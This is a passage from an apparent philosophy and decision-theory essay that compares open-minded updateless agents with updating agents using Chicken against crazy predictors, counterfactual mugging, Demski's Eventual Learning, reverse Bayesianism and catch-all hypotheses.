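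This is a good reply to the charge that open-minded agents are gullible, but a weaker one to the charge that they gain nothing over updating agents. In the proposers' example, a fully aware agent would have wanted to swerve, and only a closed-minded agent fails to. An updating agent that has thought of crazy predictors also swerves, simply because a car is coming at it. A commenter on Demski's defence of open-minded updatelessness complained that revising one's prior once one finds oneself in a bad world is "just not being updateless" and gives up the strategic gains. In Chicken at p = 0.5, that fairly describes the result, though not the reasoning. The proposers could have given a better answer using p = 0.05, where the threat makes Alice aware of something but she still refuses to give in.

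The proposers claim that others gain only by revealing what the agent would have wanted to know. In Chicken, this is true on average. A normal predictor profits from making Alice aware of crazy predictors only if this changes what she does, which happens only if yielding scores better on the revised prior. In that case, she would have wanted to know. But only a normal predictor dares in order to make her aware of crazy ones, and in a game against a normal predictor she would have been better off not knowing.

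The argument weakens further when someone can reveal one possibility and keep quiet about another. Suppose that there are also bluffers, which dare but turn aside at the last moment if Alice keeps going, so that daring against them gets her 0. Alice has thought of neither crazy predictors nor bluffers, and a normal predictor's dare brings only the crazy ones to mind. She revises her prior to 0.8 for normal and 0.2 for crazy. Always daring now scores −2 and yielding scores −1, so she yields. If she had thought of the bluffers as well, her revised prior might have been this:

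| Type | Prior | Always dare | Yield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.32 | 0 | −1 |
| Crazy | 0.08 | −10 | −1 |
| Bluffer | 0.60 | 0 | −1 |
| Score | | −0.8 | −1 |

The normal type is still four times as likely as the crazy one, but always daring is now the better policy. Alice would have followed it if nobody had told her anything. The partial news therefore made her worse off by the standard of her fully aware self, although she would have welcomed it at the time, when she had only two types in mind. The normal predictor had good reason to tell her.

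Economists have begun to study disclosures of this kind. In Francetich and Schipper (2025), *Rationalizable Screening and Disclosure under Unawareness*, a buyer wants to commission some work but has not thought of all the costs a supplier might have. Before she offers him a choice of contracts, he can make her aware of some or all of the missing possibilities. If he does, she has to consider both the kinds of supplier she had not thought of and what his decision to tell her suggests about which kind he is.

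An open-minded agent can use such clues, since its policy may prescribe different acts depending on who told it what. This gives it a defence against some of the threats that worried Kokotajlo. In a variant of the example, a dare no longer makes Alice think of crazy predictors. She thinks of them only if the predictor warns her about them, and only normal predictors do that. What she does after a warning followed by a dare then matters only in games against normal predictors. If she would swerve, they will warn her, dare and win, and she will get −1. If she would dare, they will foresee it and swerve, and she will get 0. The open-minded Alice therefore plans to dare after a warning, whatever the value of p. This plan never makes her crash, because no predictor that warns her will go on to dare. An updating Alice would swerve, even though she had learned from the warning that the predictor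 was normal, so here the two agents differ at p = 0.5 as well.

The threat in the original example works because Alice cannot tell a normal predictor's dare from a crazy one's, so she cannot resist normal predictors without also crashing into crazy ones.

A rival that threatens Alice because it foresees that she will give in is normal by the definition above, since it would have backed off had it foreseen otherwise. A rival that commits to its threat before finding out what she will do is crazy, because it will carry on regardless. Committing early therefore turns normal opponents into crazy ones. If fewer than one in ten opponents do this, an open-minded Alice who estimates the proportion correctly will dare, and those that committed early will crash. If more than one in ten do, she will yield, and those that committed early will win. So Kokotajlo was right that the race to commit first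 could continue. Against an updating agent, however, a rival that commits first wins even if no others do.

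## A coin bet first heard of after the coin has landed

In Chicken, the open-minded Alice acts differently from an updating Alice only if she thinks crazy predictors are rare. In counterfactual mugging, the two act differently at almost any prior. In *Counterfactual Mugging*, Vladimir Nesov (2009) imagined that Omega, a predictor known for perfect honesty, has tossed a fair coin. It landed tails, so Omega asks you for $100. Had it landed heads, Omega would have given you $10,000, but only if it predicted that you would hand over the $100 on tails. You will never meet Omega again, and paying brings you nothing.

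If you had known of the bet in advance, you could have prepared for it, for instance by signing a contract to forfeit $1,000 if you refused to pay Omega. Nesov rules this out by having you learn of the bet and the result at the same time, after the coin has landed.

That condition also makes the problem a test of open-mindedness. Suppose a librarian has never conceived of anyone rewarding people for what they would have done if a coin had landed the other way. Omega tells her about itself, the bet and the result in a single sentence. Her awareness grows just as she makes an observation, so she never considers the bet without knowing that she has lost it.

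### What each agent does

If she is closed-minded, she has no plan for this bet. She could do whatever comes closest to her old plan, which presumably means giving nothing to strangers who offer nothing in return, so she would refuse. Or, as Macé and colleagues also suggested, she could be open-minded only in the cases her plan doesn't cover, and then she may pay. Closed-mindedness alone therefore doesn't determine whether she pays.

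If she is an updating agent, she conditions on tails, and her probability of heads drops to zero. Paying would then cost her $100 and refusing would cost her nothing, so she refuses. According to LessWrong Wiki's *Counterfactual mugging*, causal and evidential decision theory also favor refusing. Causal decision theory counts only what an act brings about, while evidential decision theory also counts what the act is evidence for. Once she knows that the coin landed tails, paying can neither bring about a $10,000 reward nor be evidence of one.

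If she is open-minded, she asks what probability heads should have had at time 0, and answers one half.

| Policy | Heads (1/2) | Tails (1/2) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay if asked | 10,000 | −100 | 4,950 |
| Refuse if asked | 0 | 0 | 0 |

So she pays. These scores leave out the probability that Omega would turn up, which her revised prior also has to cover because she learned of Omega only today. Including it doesn't change her choice. If she thinks she should have given Omega's bet a chance of one in a million, paying scores about half a cent and refusing still scores zero.

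The coin doesn't need to be fair either. If h is the prior probability of heads, paying is worthwhile when

h × 10,000 − (1 − h) × 100 > 0,

which means that h must be greater than 100/10,100, or 1/101. The open-minded and updating agents therefore part company unless the revised prior makes heads almost impossible.

Evidence can therefore shift the librarian's prior a long way without making her refuse. Having just heard "tails", she might put h at 0.05 when she ought to put it at 0.5, but paying would still score 500 − 95 = 405. A smaller reward would leave less room for error. If Omega offered only $150, the threshold would be 100/250, or 0.4, and a slip from 0.5 to 0.35 would make her refuse.

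An ordinary updateless agent that had always known about such bets would pay too. Open-mindedness gives the same result for an agent that had not known about them. In Chicken, a closed-minded Alice did just as well as the open-minded Alice wherever the latter did better than an updating one. But the librarian has no earlier plan under which she would pay.

### Which parts of the news count

The librarian can consistently rely on Omega's word that the coin was fair while disregarding its word that the coin landed tails, all without conditioning on anything. She is choosing what to do on hearing that a fair coin landed tails, and an honest Omega tells her this only after tossing a fair coin. Her choice makes no difference if Omega tossed a biased coin, so she can leave those cases out. She still counts the case where a fair coin landed heads, because Omega then pays her according to what she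 would have done on hearing that it landed tails.

Omega's honesty matters more. When one reader replied to Nesov's post posing as Omega and asked everyone for $100, another answered, "I don't believe you." Suppose the librarian's revised prior gives some probability to swindlers who tell the same story and never pay. If her policy is to pay, each swindler costs her $100 and each honest Omega earns her $4,950 on average. She should refuse if, at time 0, a swindler was more than 49.5 times as likely to approach her as an honest Omega.

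Another reader of *Counterfactual Mugging* invented "No-mega", which gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused Omega. If the two were equally likely at time 0, refusing would be the better policy. The librarian should pay only if No-mega was less than 0.495 times as likely as Omega. Someone objected that Omega's existence is nearly certain now that it has appeared, while No-mega's is still as doubtful as before. Only an agent that updates could use this argument, because Omega's appearance is an observation. The open-minded librarian needs another reason to think No-mega is less likely than Omega.

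### Building the prior after the result

A critic might object that the librarian settled on one half only after she had heard "tails", and that changing probabilities after hearing a result looks like updating.

A footnote in *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* notes that theorists do much the same when they apply the standard updateless theory to counterfactual mugging. In some problems, they can read the agent's prior directly from the story. Demski's example is Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor has filled a box or left it empty according to what it expects the agent to choose. But counterfactual mugging opens with Omega reporting that the coin landed tails. Taken at face value, the story gives heads a probability of zero, and an updateless agent with that prior would refuse to pay. To reach the well-known verdict that the agent should pay, a theorist has to construct a prior in which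 the coin is still 50-50. Demski describes this as one way to state the main point of the post.

Defenders of open-mindedness can use this to argue that if working out a 50-50 prior after learning the result is updating, then the classic updateless agent that pays Omega has updated too. The critic would also be using the word "updating" for a step that raises the probability of heads from zero to one half, whereas conditioning on tails lowers it from one half to zero.

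The reply answers the complaint about timing, because the comparison shows that building a prior late does not by itself make a procedure updating. It does not show that the librarian will build her prior correctly. Demski adds that anyone stating the problem can remove the ambiguity by specifying the prior at the start. On that reading, the classic agent had a 50-50 prior all along, and the storyteller mentioned it late. The librarian had no prior about the bet, so she has to specify one herself, as the theorist does for the classic agent, when she already knows the result.

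The librarian also has to explain why one half is the correct probability. On a purely subjective view of probability, the coin lands one way or the other and "50-50" describes somebody's ignorance, but she was never in that state of ignorance about this coin. Demski suggests a standard that doesn't depend on anyone's past beliefs. A toss is fair if one can naturally see it as part of a long series that settles near 50-50 and has no other exploitable pattern. By this standard she can defend one half even though she never believed it.

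### The same coin every week

Demski's 2024 version of the problem makes it harder to keep paying. Omega comes back every week, forever, and asks for another $100 because of the same toss. If the coin had landed heads, Omega would have paid $10,000 for each week in which it predicted she would pay on tails. To keep things simple, suppose Omega explains all of this on its first visit.

Before discounting, each week in which she is willing to pay adds 4,950 to her policy's score. Fifty years of visits would cost her $260,000 if the coin landed tails and bring her $26 million if it landed heads. Demski values every dollar equally and discounts later weeks, which keeps the total finite. Every week's contribution is still positive, so always paying scores higher than any policy that stops.

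Under the 2023 definition, an open-minded librarian pays every time. She revises her prior when she conceives of something new, which never happens after the first week. The hundredth request gives her no reason to think that the coin's probability should have started below 1/101. She might change her mind if she came to accept a different principle for setting priors, but she would not get one just because more weeks had passed.

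An updating librarian never pays, because the single coin has already landed tails for every week to come and paying can't win her the $10,000. She might pay if Omega tossed a new coin each week. According to the LessWrong Wiki, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky has argued that one should pay if the problem keeps recurring, because paying improves one's chance of getting the $10,000 next time.

By the hundredth week she would have given up $10,000, and Demski expects many people in her place would feel foolish. *Pitfalls of Building UDT Agents* (UDT is short for updateless decision theory) similarly criticizes updateless agents in general. It says that their prior "never washes out", and that people who have made no binding commitments "should not pay taxes to imaginary worlds".

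Some commenters on Demski's post did not share the feeling. One added up fifty years of payments and thought the bet was pretty good. Another saw no real difference between the weekly visits and a single visit at which Omega asks for a recurring payment. Demski conceded that the example mostly persuades people who already agree with it.

### Conditioning after a delay

The post then describes a principle, Eventual Learning, that would let the librarian stop. Her prior is P₀, which has to be the revised one because her original prior did not contain Omega. Pₙ is P₀ conditioned on everything she has observed up to week n. In week t, she follows the policy that scores best on Pₙ with n = f(t), where f is a function that never decreases and eventually passes every number.

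Suppose f(t) is t/10 rounded down. In weeks 1 to 9 it equals 0, so she uses P₀, in which heads has a probability of one half, and pays. In week 10 it equals 1. She now uses P₁, which takes in the news that the coin landed tails, and she refuses from then on. Here are the results for four choices of f, without discounting:

| f(t) | Weeks in which she pays | Cost on tails | Reward on heads | Score on P₀ |
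|---|---|---|---|---|
| t | none | $0 | $0 | 0 |
| t − 1 | 1 | $100 | $10,000 | 4,950 |
| t/10, rounded down | 1 to 9 | $900 | $90,000 | 44,550 |
| t/100, rounded down | 1 to 99 | $9,900 | $990,000 | 490,050 |

The top row is ordinary updating. If f(t) = t, she has always conditioned on everything she has seen by the time she chooses. Her willingness to pay on tails would still earn her money on heads, but heads now has probability zero and adds nothing to any policy's score. Demski describes an agent that uses Pₙ at time n as "completely updateful and not UDT at all".

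Judged by P₀, a slower f always does better here, and there is always a slower one available, so she can't use her prior to decide when to stop slowing down. Demski does not propose a particular rate or endorse Eventual Learning as a requirement of rationality. Demski's aim was to show how easily an updateless agent can fail to learn.

The failure is more obvious when the prior includes something outlandish. Demski imagines an agent whose prior gave it a 50 per cent chance of ending up in Lizard World, where lizards give a reward of R to anyone whose policy matches what an updating agent would do. A policy of refusing Omega scores R/2 and a policy of paying scores 4,950/2, so if R is above 4,950, an updateless agent refuses Omega on Earth even though it can see that it is on Earth. An open-minded agent that first thought of the lizards halfway through its life would have the same problem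 if its revised prior gave them enough weight.

A commenter asked why this was worse than an ordinary Bayesian never eating apples because a god might reward abstainers after death. Demski answered that an updating agent's evidence can count against such a god. For an updateless agent, only the prior probability of Lizard World matters, no matter how much of Earth it sees.

Eventual Learning gets rid of the lizards, because with f(t) equal to t/10 rounded down, the agent has conditioned on being on Earth by week 10. If Omega tosses a fresh coin each week, the agent pays whenever Omega asks after that, because its conditioning lags behind the latest toss. In week 50 it has conditioned only on evidence from the first five weeks, which is irrelevant to the fiftieth toss. Conditioning on old evidence has made it more willing to pay Omega. Demski wanted this result and hoped for a learning rate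 slow enough that an agent facing independent coins would eventually learn to hand over the $100.

Demski also considered leaving the updateless theory alone and restricting the prior. An agent satisfies a condition called Learning-UDT if, for every n, there comes a time after which all its decisions maximise expected utility according to Pₙ. This includes P₀, so the agent's decisions must eventually be optimal under its original prior as well as under every conditioned version. That is possible with fresh coins, because after week n paying is optimal under all the priors from P₀ to Pₙ. It is impossible when there is only one coin, since every week paying is optimal under P₀ but refusing is optimal under P₁. An agent can therefore satisfy Learning-UDT only if its prior excludes cross-branch dependence that goes on forever. The interlocutor in Demski's dialogue asks why reality should fit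 that restriction, and Demski concedes for now that it need not.

### Two proposals with one name

A LessWrong summary of open-minded updatelessness, which Demski last edited in May 2026, lists the 2023 and 2024 posts together and describes their shared idea as allowing "some changes in probabilities, without fully updating on evidence". But the two proposals lead to different behavior in the weekly problem. Under the 2023 proposal, the librarian never conditions on the toss and pays forever. Under Eventual Learning, she conditions on every observation after a delay, whether or not she has conceived of anything new, and eventually stops paying.

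Only Eventual Learning has ordinary updating as a special case, which occurs when the delay is zero. Even with a long delay, the agent ends up with the same beliefs about any given toss as an updating agent. The objection that revising the prior is just conditioning is therefore true of Eventual Learning, as Demski acknowledges, but it isn't true of the 2023 proposal.

The commenter who complained that such revision is "just not being updateless" argued more broadly that an agent that updates can fall into traps, because some information harms whoever acts on it, while an agent that doesn't update is stuck with its plan forever. The commenter thought that no general theory can escape this choice, and that researchers would do better to study which updates are safe for people in their actual surroundings. Demski replied that an agent facing repeated offers can get part of each benefit by accepting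 finitely many times or some fraction of the time. The commenter answered that an agent with five identical problems can update in some and not in others, but still has to choose in each one. Demski thought the two views were compatible.

They are compatible, as the librarian's nine payments show. She limits her loss on tails to $900 and would still have collected $90,000 on heads. But judged by P₀, every refusal from week 10 onwards costs her an expected $4,950, and she never gets both benefits in the same week. Demski mentions that randomising could divide even a single offer. If Omega scaled its reward to her chance of paying, a 30 per cent chance would be worth an expected $1,485. A later reviewer of *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* agreed that nobody can be perfectly updateless and also learn, but would stick to the prior about physical facts and learn only about logical ones. On that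 view she should go on paying, since a coin toss is a physical fact.

Dividing up the benefits works here because Omega rewards each week separately, which a rival making a threat might not do. Suppose Alice follows Eventual Learning with a delay that would make her hold out against a siege for nine weeks and surrender in the tenth. A rival that foresees this and can sustain a ten-week siege will start one. Alice will suffer for nine weeks before giving in, which is worse than surrendering on the first day. The commenter had asked why anyone should expect not to be punished for this kind of update. Demski was willing to assume that such punishment wouldn't happen to get clean theoretical results, provided the theory still worked tolerably well when the assumption failed.

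The librarian would also want to stop herself from changing. In week 1 she still uses P₀, and by P₀ all the later payments are worth making, so she would gladly sign a contract to keep paying after week 9. Demski's interlocutor objects that any agent that updates has a similar incentive to make itself updateless. In 2024 Demski answered that nobody had proved that an updateless agent would want to stay updateless, either. That answer is weaker now because Demski and colleagues sketched proofs that one would, for several versions of updateless theory, in 2025. Demski's second answer does not depend on the lack of a proof. An agent with a broad prior can see that it has trouble learning, and would probably want to modify itself to get rid of the nonsense.

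## A hypothesis that had been covered by "something I have not thought of"

Chicken and counterfactual mugging show that open-minded and updating agents can act differently. The complaint about beliefs could still be right, because the agent's move to a revised prior might just be conditioning. That depends on whether the agent previously had no beliefs about possibilities it had not thought of, or had set aside some probability for "something I have not thought of".

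### Conditioning in reverse

An agent might reserve no probability for hypotheses it has not thought of. If P(X or Y) = 1, then P(X or Y given E) is still 1 whatever E the agent observes, so no probability is left for a new hypothesis Z that is incompatible with both. Alice was in this position before she thought of crazy predictors, except that her only hypothesis was the normal predictor.

The best-known rule for such cases comes from economics. Karni and Vierø (2010), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, observe that conditioning can only shrink an agent's set of possibilities, whereas people also discover new ones. Columbus, for example, found a continent he could not have listed among the possible outcomes of his voyage. Under their rule, each old possibility loses the same fraction of its probability to the new ones, so the ratios between the old ones stay the same.

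The moviegoer followed this rule when she thought of dramas. Her revised prior halved each of her four old probabilities and gave dramas the remaining half. If she conditioned the revised prior on "it is not a drama", she would double all four numbers and get her old prior back. In general, under this rule,

P_old(A) = P_new(A given that one of the old hypotheses is true).

An update would therefore take her from the new prior to the old one, and she went the other way.

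A prior and an observation determine the result of conditioning, but going backwards from that result doesn't determine the prior. The moviegoer could have given dramas a probability of 0.1 or 0.9 instead of 0.5, and conditioning on "it is not a drama" would still have returned the old prior. Karni and Vierø acknowledge that their theory doesn't determine how much probability a new event should get. They don't think this puts it at a disadvantage, since ordinary Bayesian theory doesn't specify an agent's starting prior either.

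They derive the rule from the assumption that if two acts have the same result in every newly discovered state, the discovery should not change which of them the agent prefers. Suppose someone offers the moviegoer a choice between two bets on tonight's film, and both are off if the film turns out to be a drama. On this assumption, thinking of dramas gives her no reason to switch bets.

The main objection is that a new hypothesis can change the relative probabilities of the old ones. Steele and Stefánsson describe someone who sees their partner enter their best friend's house and concludes that the two are having an affair. The person then hears that the two might be planning a surprise party, which makes an affair less likely relative to an innocent friendship. Mahtani (2020) argues in *Awareness growth and dispositional attitudes* that no plausible restriction of the rule gives the right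 results.

Roussos (2024) replies in *Awareness revision and belief extension* that Mahtani's cases require settling how the agent's set of propositions changes before asking how to spread probability over it.

A counterexample in Pettigrew's *How should your beliefs change when your awareness grows?* comes very close to open-minded updatelessness. You know nothing about Jan's politics, so you give "liberal", "centrist" and "conservative" a third each. Then you discover that liberals divide into ordoliberals and classical liberals, and you give each of the four positions a quarter. You now think Jan is twice as likely to be a liberal as a conservative, when before you thought the two equally likely. Pettigrew thinks this is reasonable, and has you defend it by saying that you would have set your priors this way had you known of all the positions from the outset. Macé and colleagues use much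 the same standard for a revised prior. So an open-minded agent will sometimes change the ratios between old hypotheses, and then conditioning the new prior on the old hypotheses won't recover the old prior.

Schipper (2025), in *Confidence in the Prior and Reverse Bayesianism*, asks why an agent should keep the old ratios once the prior they came from has proved incomplete. In Schipper's model, an agent has several candidate priors and uses the one it trusts most. Suppose it has 0.9 confidence in a prior that makes rain and no rain equally likely, and 0.1 in one that makes rain twice as likely as no rain. It then becomes aware of hail, and sees ten equally good ways to extend the first prior to cover hail but only one way to extend the second. Each extension of the first prior gets a confidence of 0.09, while the extension of the second keeps the full 0.1, so the agent uses that one. The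 agent kept the old ratios when it extended each prior, yet it now thinks rain is twice as likely as no rain.

### Evidence the agent cannot put into words

A critic can say that the agent did observe something when the new hypothesis came to mind, but had no words for it. A detailed enough description might show that the change was conditioning. In 1982 Persi Diaconis and Sandy Zabell worked out exactly when a change can be described this way, and Huttegger's *Superconditioning* (2024) restates and extends their result.

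Let P be the agent's probabilities before the change and P′ its probabilities afterwards, over the same possibilities. The critic needs a larger space, with probabilities Q, that meets two requirements. Q must agree with P about the agent's own possibilities, and the space must contain some event E, with a probability above zero, such that conditioning Q on E produces P′. The agent need not have any concept of E. Diaconis and Zabell proved that such a space exists if and only if there is some number B for which

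P′(ω) ≤ B × P(ω) for every possibility ω.

The condition is necessary because conditioning on E divides by Q(E) and so cannot raise the probability of any possibility by more than a factor of 1/Q(E).

Suppose a walker's probability of rain goes from 0.5 to 0.8 because of something about the light that she can't describe. The probability has grown by a factor of 1.6, so the condition holds with B = 1.6. In the larger space, E stands for whatever she noticed, and the probabilities are 0.5 for "rain and E", 0.125 for "dry and E" and 0.375 for "dry without E". The probability of rain is still 0.5 before conditioning on E, and conditioning raises it to 0.5/0.625 = 0.8.

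When there are finitely many possibilities, a change fails the condition only if it raises a probability from zero. Such a change fails because zero multiplied by any B is still zero. In Chicken, Alice goes from probability 1 for the normal type and 0 for the crazy type to, say, 0.95 and 0.05, so no hidden evidence could turn her change into conditioning.

The critic might object that never having thought of a hypothesis is not the same as giving it probability zero. But if the agent gave it no probability at all, her change of mind still isn't conditioning. Her old probabilities then held only on the assumption that her list of hypotheses was complete, and she drops that assumption when she thinks of crazy predictors, whereas conditioning would add an assumption.

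The theorem gives the defender less support when a new hypothesis splits an old one. Steele and Stefánsson call this refinement, as opposed to expansion. Your probability that Jan is a liberal rose from a third to a half, which satisfies the condition with B = 1.5, so a critic could describe the change as an update on something you noticed, even though you noticed nothing about Jan.

A change fails the test if even a larger space can't represent it as conditioning. Huttegger concludes that, at least to a first approximation, nothing the agent learned supports such a change, and it is irrational. That seems right for an agent that had considered crazy predictors, ruled them out completely and then started treating them as possible again. But Huttegger's agent has the same possibilities before and after the change, which isn't true of Alice.

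### Dagon's advice

Dagon, the commenter on the 2023 proposal, thought Alice should not have started with a closed list. Alice could allow for her model's imperfection by being more cautious, but Dagon wrote that this just "collapses to a different-but-still-specific probability distribution". On that view, she needs no special theory of awareness growth.

Suppose she takes the advice and assigns probability 0.2 to a catch-all hypothesis. She guesses that always daring would be worth −3 against opponents she can't describe. Yielding is worth −1 against any opponent.

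| Type | Prior | Always dare | Yield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.80 | 0 | −1 |
| Something else | 0.20 | −3 | −1 |
| Score | | −0.6 | −1 |

She plans to always dare. Then she thinks of the crazy type and gives it 0.15 of the 0.2.

| Type | Prior | Always dare | Yield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.80 | 0 | −1 |
| Crazy | 0.15 | −10 | −1 |
| Something else | 0.05 | −3 | −1 |
| Score | | −1.65 | −1 |

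Now yielding is better.

This concedes a good deal to the critic. The Diaconis–Zabell condition is no longer an obstacle, because the crazy type came out of a hypothesis that already had a probability of 0.2. The catch-all can also provide some of the benefit of open-mindedness in advance. If Alice had guessed −6 instead of −3, daring would have scored −1.2 at the start, and she would never have planned to dare. A critic can also cite *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, in which de Canson defends catch-alls and argues that orthodox Bayesianism suits awareness growth particularly well. For de Canson, awareness growth is an increase in the capacity to discern possibilities, so it is always refinement.

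But Alice has not conditioned on anything. Conditioning rules out some possibilities and scales up the probabilities of the rest, but Alice still gives the normal type 0.8 and everything else a total of 0.2. Schipper describes the same pattern with an urn, where an agent gives red a probability of a half, blue a quarter and "a new colour" a quarter. When the agent draws a green ball, it splits the last quarter between green and colours it has yet to see, and leaves the probabilities of red and blue unchanged.

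Alice's estimate of how daring would go against a predictor that isn't normal has changed from −3 to −1.65/0.2 = −8.25. The critic can count this as an update only if the −3 was an average of the estimates she thought she might arrive at. Huttegger extends the theorem to an agent that could end up with any of several sets of probabilities. For such an agent, the changes can all be conditioning if and only if its present probabilities are a weighted average of the possible later ones.

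Suppose Alice had expected to name some of the unknown opponents, with a 0.3 chance that this would lower her estimate to −8.25 and a 0.7 chance that it would raise it to −0.75. The average is −3, and arriving at −8.25 would be an observation she had allowed for. Her original policy could have covered it, so she would not need to revise her prior. In the example, Alice had not allowed for this. Her −3 was a rough estimate for opponents she couldn't describe, and now that she can describe some of them, she thinks it was too optimistic. She also can't keep the −3 by revaluing the rest of the catch-all, because the remaining 0.05 would have to be worth +18 to her, and the best she can get in this game is 0.

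Real agents probably fall somewhere in between. Someone who has often been surprised may have a fair idea of how surprises tend to turn out. The better the original figure reflected that experience, the more the change looks like an update.

Dagon appealed to a version of the averaging requirement, known on LessWrong as conservation of expected evidence. Under this requirement, an agent can't expect its probabilities to move in a particular direction. Dagon argued that if Alice expected to become more confident that she was facing a crazy opponent, her prior was not what she thought it was. The proposers replied that she doesn't expect this, because at the start of their example she hasn't thought of crazy opponents. She may expect her awareness to grow without expecting her assessment of any policy to change.

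They accepted the catch-all, telling Dagon that Alice can and should have one and that it could reduce the risk of bad commitments. But she still has to decide what to do once she has thought of the crazy type. She can keep judging her plans from the standpoint of her less aware self, or she can judge them by the prior she should have had. The two tables above show these approaches, which lead to different policies.

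A catch-all also doesn't turn an open-minded agent into an updating one. Suppose Alice gives the crazy type only 0.05 of the 0.2. Always daring then scores −0.95 in total, with −0.5 from the crazy type and −0.45 from the rest of the catch-all, which still beats yielding. She therefore dares even after seeing the predictor dare, whereas an updating agent with the same prior swerves, as in the original game. With these payoffs, the open-minded Alice yields only if she gives the crazy type more than about 0.057.

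Not every agent can take Dagon's advice. Steele and Stefánsson point out that an agent seems to need some grasp of the full set of possibilities to make sense of "everything else", and it lacks that grasp. They find a more modest catch-all useful, one that stands for whatever the agent suspects it has left out. But some agents don't suspect they have left anything out, so a new hypothesis still has to come from outside their list.

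### The earlier open-mindedness

Macé and colleagues took the term "open-minded" from the philosophers Wenmackers and Romeijn, who in 2016 proposed an "open-minded Bayesianism" for scientists who think of a new theory after data have started to come in. *On the Truth-Convergence of Open-Minded Bayesianism* (Sterkenburg and de Heide, 2021) traces the idea back to work by Hilary Putnam (1963) and Abner Shimony (1970).

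An open-minded Bayesian agent conditions on evidence when it arrives. When someone proposes a new hypothesis, the agent "shaves off" some probability from its catch-all, in the philosopher John Earman's phrase. Wenmackers and Romeijn offered several versions. In the "vocal" version, the catch-all's probability is a symbol with no number attached. In the "silent" version, the agent states all its probabilities on the assumption that the truth is on its current list of hypotheses. The "hybrid" agent normally does the same, but when it hears of a new hypothesis, it goes back to its prior, shaves the catch-all to make room, and then conditions on all the data so far.

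The hybrid agent revises its prior and then conditions, so it is an updating agent in the same sense as Alice. People who want to use all their evidence therefore also need the distinction between extending a list of hypotheses and conditioning on evidence, which means it was not invented to save updatelessness.

The two operations also have different effects in the long run. If a conditioning agent gives the true hypothesis some probability at the start, its predictions will, with probability one, converge on the true chances. Sterkenburg and de Heide show that an open-minded Bayesian can lose this guarantee even after somebody has proposed the truth. In their example, a coin lands heads nine times in ten, and the agent is already considering that hypothesis. But new hypotheses keep arriving, each of which makes tails certain on the next toss. If the agent gives each new hypothesis a probability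 of 0.2 and the true one the remaining 0.8, it puts the chance of tails at 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.28 each time, when the true figure is 0.1. Its predictions never settle if new hypotheses arrive forever, but the guarantee returns if there is a limit to how many will arrive.

Sterkenburg and de Heide found that the hybrid version also fails, even though its limited catch-all can run out of probability to give away. People tend to propose hypotheses that fit the data they already have, and conditioning on those data then raises the hypotheses' probability. After only ten tosses, a false hypothesis tailored to the results can start from a prior of little more than 1/200 and end up with a posterior above 1/10. In their repair, each new hypothesis has to take its prior from a limited stock, and the agent treats it as having predicted the past data exactly as well as the agent itself did, so it gains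 nothing from fitting those data.

A limited stock would do more for Alice, because an open-minded agent judges policies by its prior. Provided her observations don't affect that prior, a hypothesis tailored to them gains nothing by fitting them. Suppose a crash is the worst any opponent can do to her. If she takes the probability of every new type from the original 0.2, always daring can never score below −2, however many types occur to her. If she had set aside less than 0.1, always daring could never score as low as −1, and nobody could make her yield by telling her about a new kind of opponent. But she would then be effectively closed-minded, and under the 2023 definition she can't fix the stock in advance. If she comes to think that crazy predictors deserved a probability of one half all along, she has to give them one half, and most of it will come from the normal type.

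If revising a prior were a form of conditioning, the arguments for conditioning should show how to do it. Pettigrew examined six of these arguments. All six support conditioning on new evidence, but when applied to awareness growth they support three different rules. Anything Goes places no constraint on the new probabilities, the Weak Reflection Principle constrains them modestly, and Conservatism is implausibly strict. Pettigrew concludes that awareness growth leaves an agent much more freedom than new evidence does.

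The first of the six arguments, which Peter Brown published in 1976, starts from a list of everything the agent might learn and concerns advance plans for what to believe in each case. One obstacle is that Alice can't plan for thinking of crazy predictors until she has thought of them. As Steele and Stefánsson note, an agent can plan for awareness growth at most under some generic description.

This counts against the complaint about beliefs, but it gives the open-minded agent little guidance. If any probability is permissible, Alice makes no mistake in the original game whether she assigns crazy predictors 0.05 or 0.5, and her choice between crashing and swerving depends on which figure she happens to find natural.

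## A new hypothesis that arrives together with evidence for it

If, as Pettigrew found, the standard arguments leave the probability of a new hypothesis largely open, Alice needs another basis for the probability she assigns to crazy predictors. She will probably draw on what she knows about predictors, some of which she may have learned after time 0, so her observations could influence the revised prior. Each of the earlier cases stipulated the prior, so they could not show how much this matters.

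For Macé and colleagues, the revised prior is the one the agent now judges it "should have assigned" at time 0. When they defended the proposal against Kokotajlo, they instead described it as the prior the agent would have had if it had been fully aware from the start. These descriptions can give different priors once the agent has learned something besides the new possibility. Suppose Alice has since read that most predictors are crazy. Her earlier self, even if fully aware, would not have read this and might have set the probability p of crazy predictors at 0.05, whereas Alice now judges that she should have set it much higher.

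Kokotajlo found the "reconstructed-prior business" fishy. To rebuild its prior, an agent has to remove everything it has learned by observation and keep everything it has learned by reasoning, and Kokotajlo doubted that the two are so distinct. Removing the observations looks difficult even if we ignore what an agent learns by calculation. The proposers suggest that Alice think about how evolution shapes her opponents, weighting each evolutionary process by her prior credence in it. This weighting excludes her latest observations, but nobody knows what evolution tends to produce without having observed a good deal.

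Much of this knowledge is harmless, because time 0 is the point from which Alice evaluates her policies, not the moment of her birth, and any biology she knew by then belongs in her prior. *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* similarly points out that a realistic agent has been around for a while and needs a fair amount of evidence just to know which decision problem it faces. The doubtful cases are the things Alice learns after time 0.

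### A file on a hundred predictors

Suppose the predictor has dared and Alice, puzzled, finds a file on the hundred predictors that used this road before. Each faced a driver who was certain not to yield. A normal predictor would have swerved, so those that dared were crazy. Alice first thinks of the crazy type while reading the file. If she had thought of it some other way, she would have put p at 0.05. The payoffs are the same as before, so she dares if p is below 1/10.

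She could treat the file as evidence and set it aside, or she could use the proportion it shows as her prior.

| Crazy predictors in the file | File set aside | File used for the prior | Updating agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | p = 0.05, dares | p = 0.8, swerves | swerves |
| 2 | p = 0.05, dares | p = 0.02, dares | swerves |

When the file shows 80 crazy predictors, using it makes the open-minded Alice act like an updating agent, as the complaint about leakage predicts. When it shows 2, the leak is equally complete, but she still dares while the updating agent swerves. The file even strengthens her case for daring, raising its score from −0.5 to −0.2. Background evidence can move p in either direction, and the two agents make the same choice only if p ends up above the threshold.

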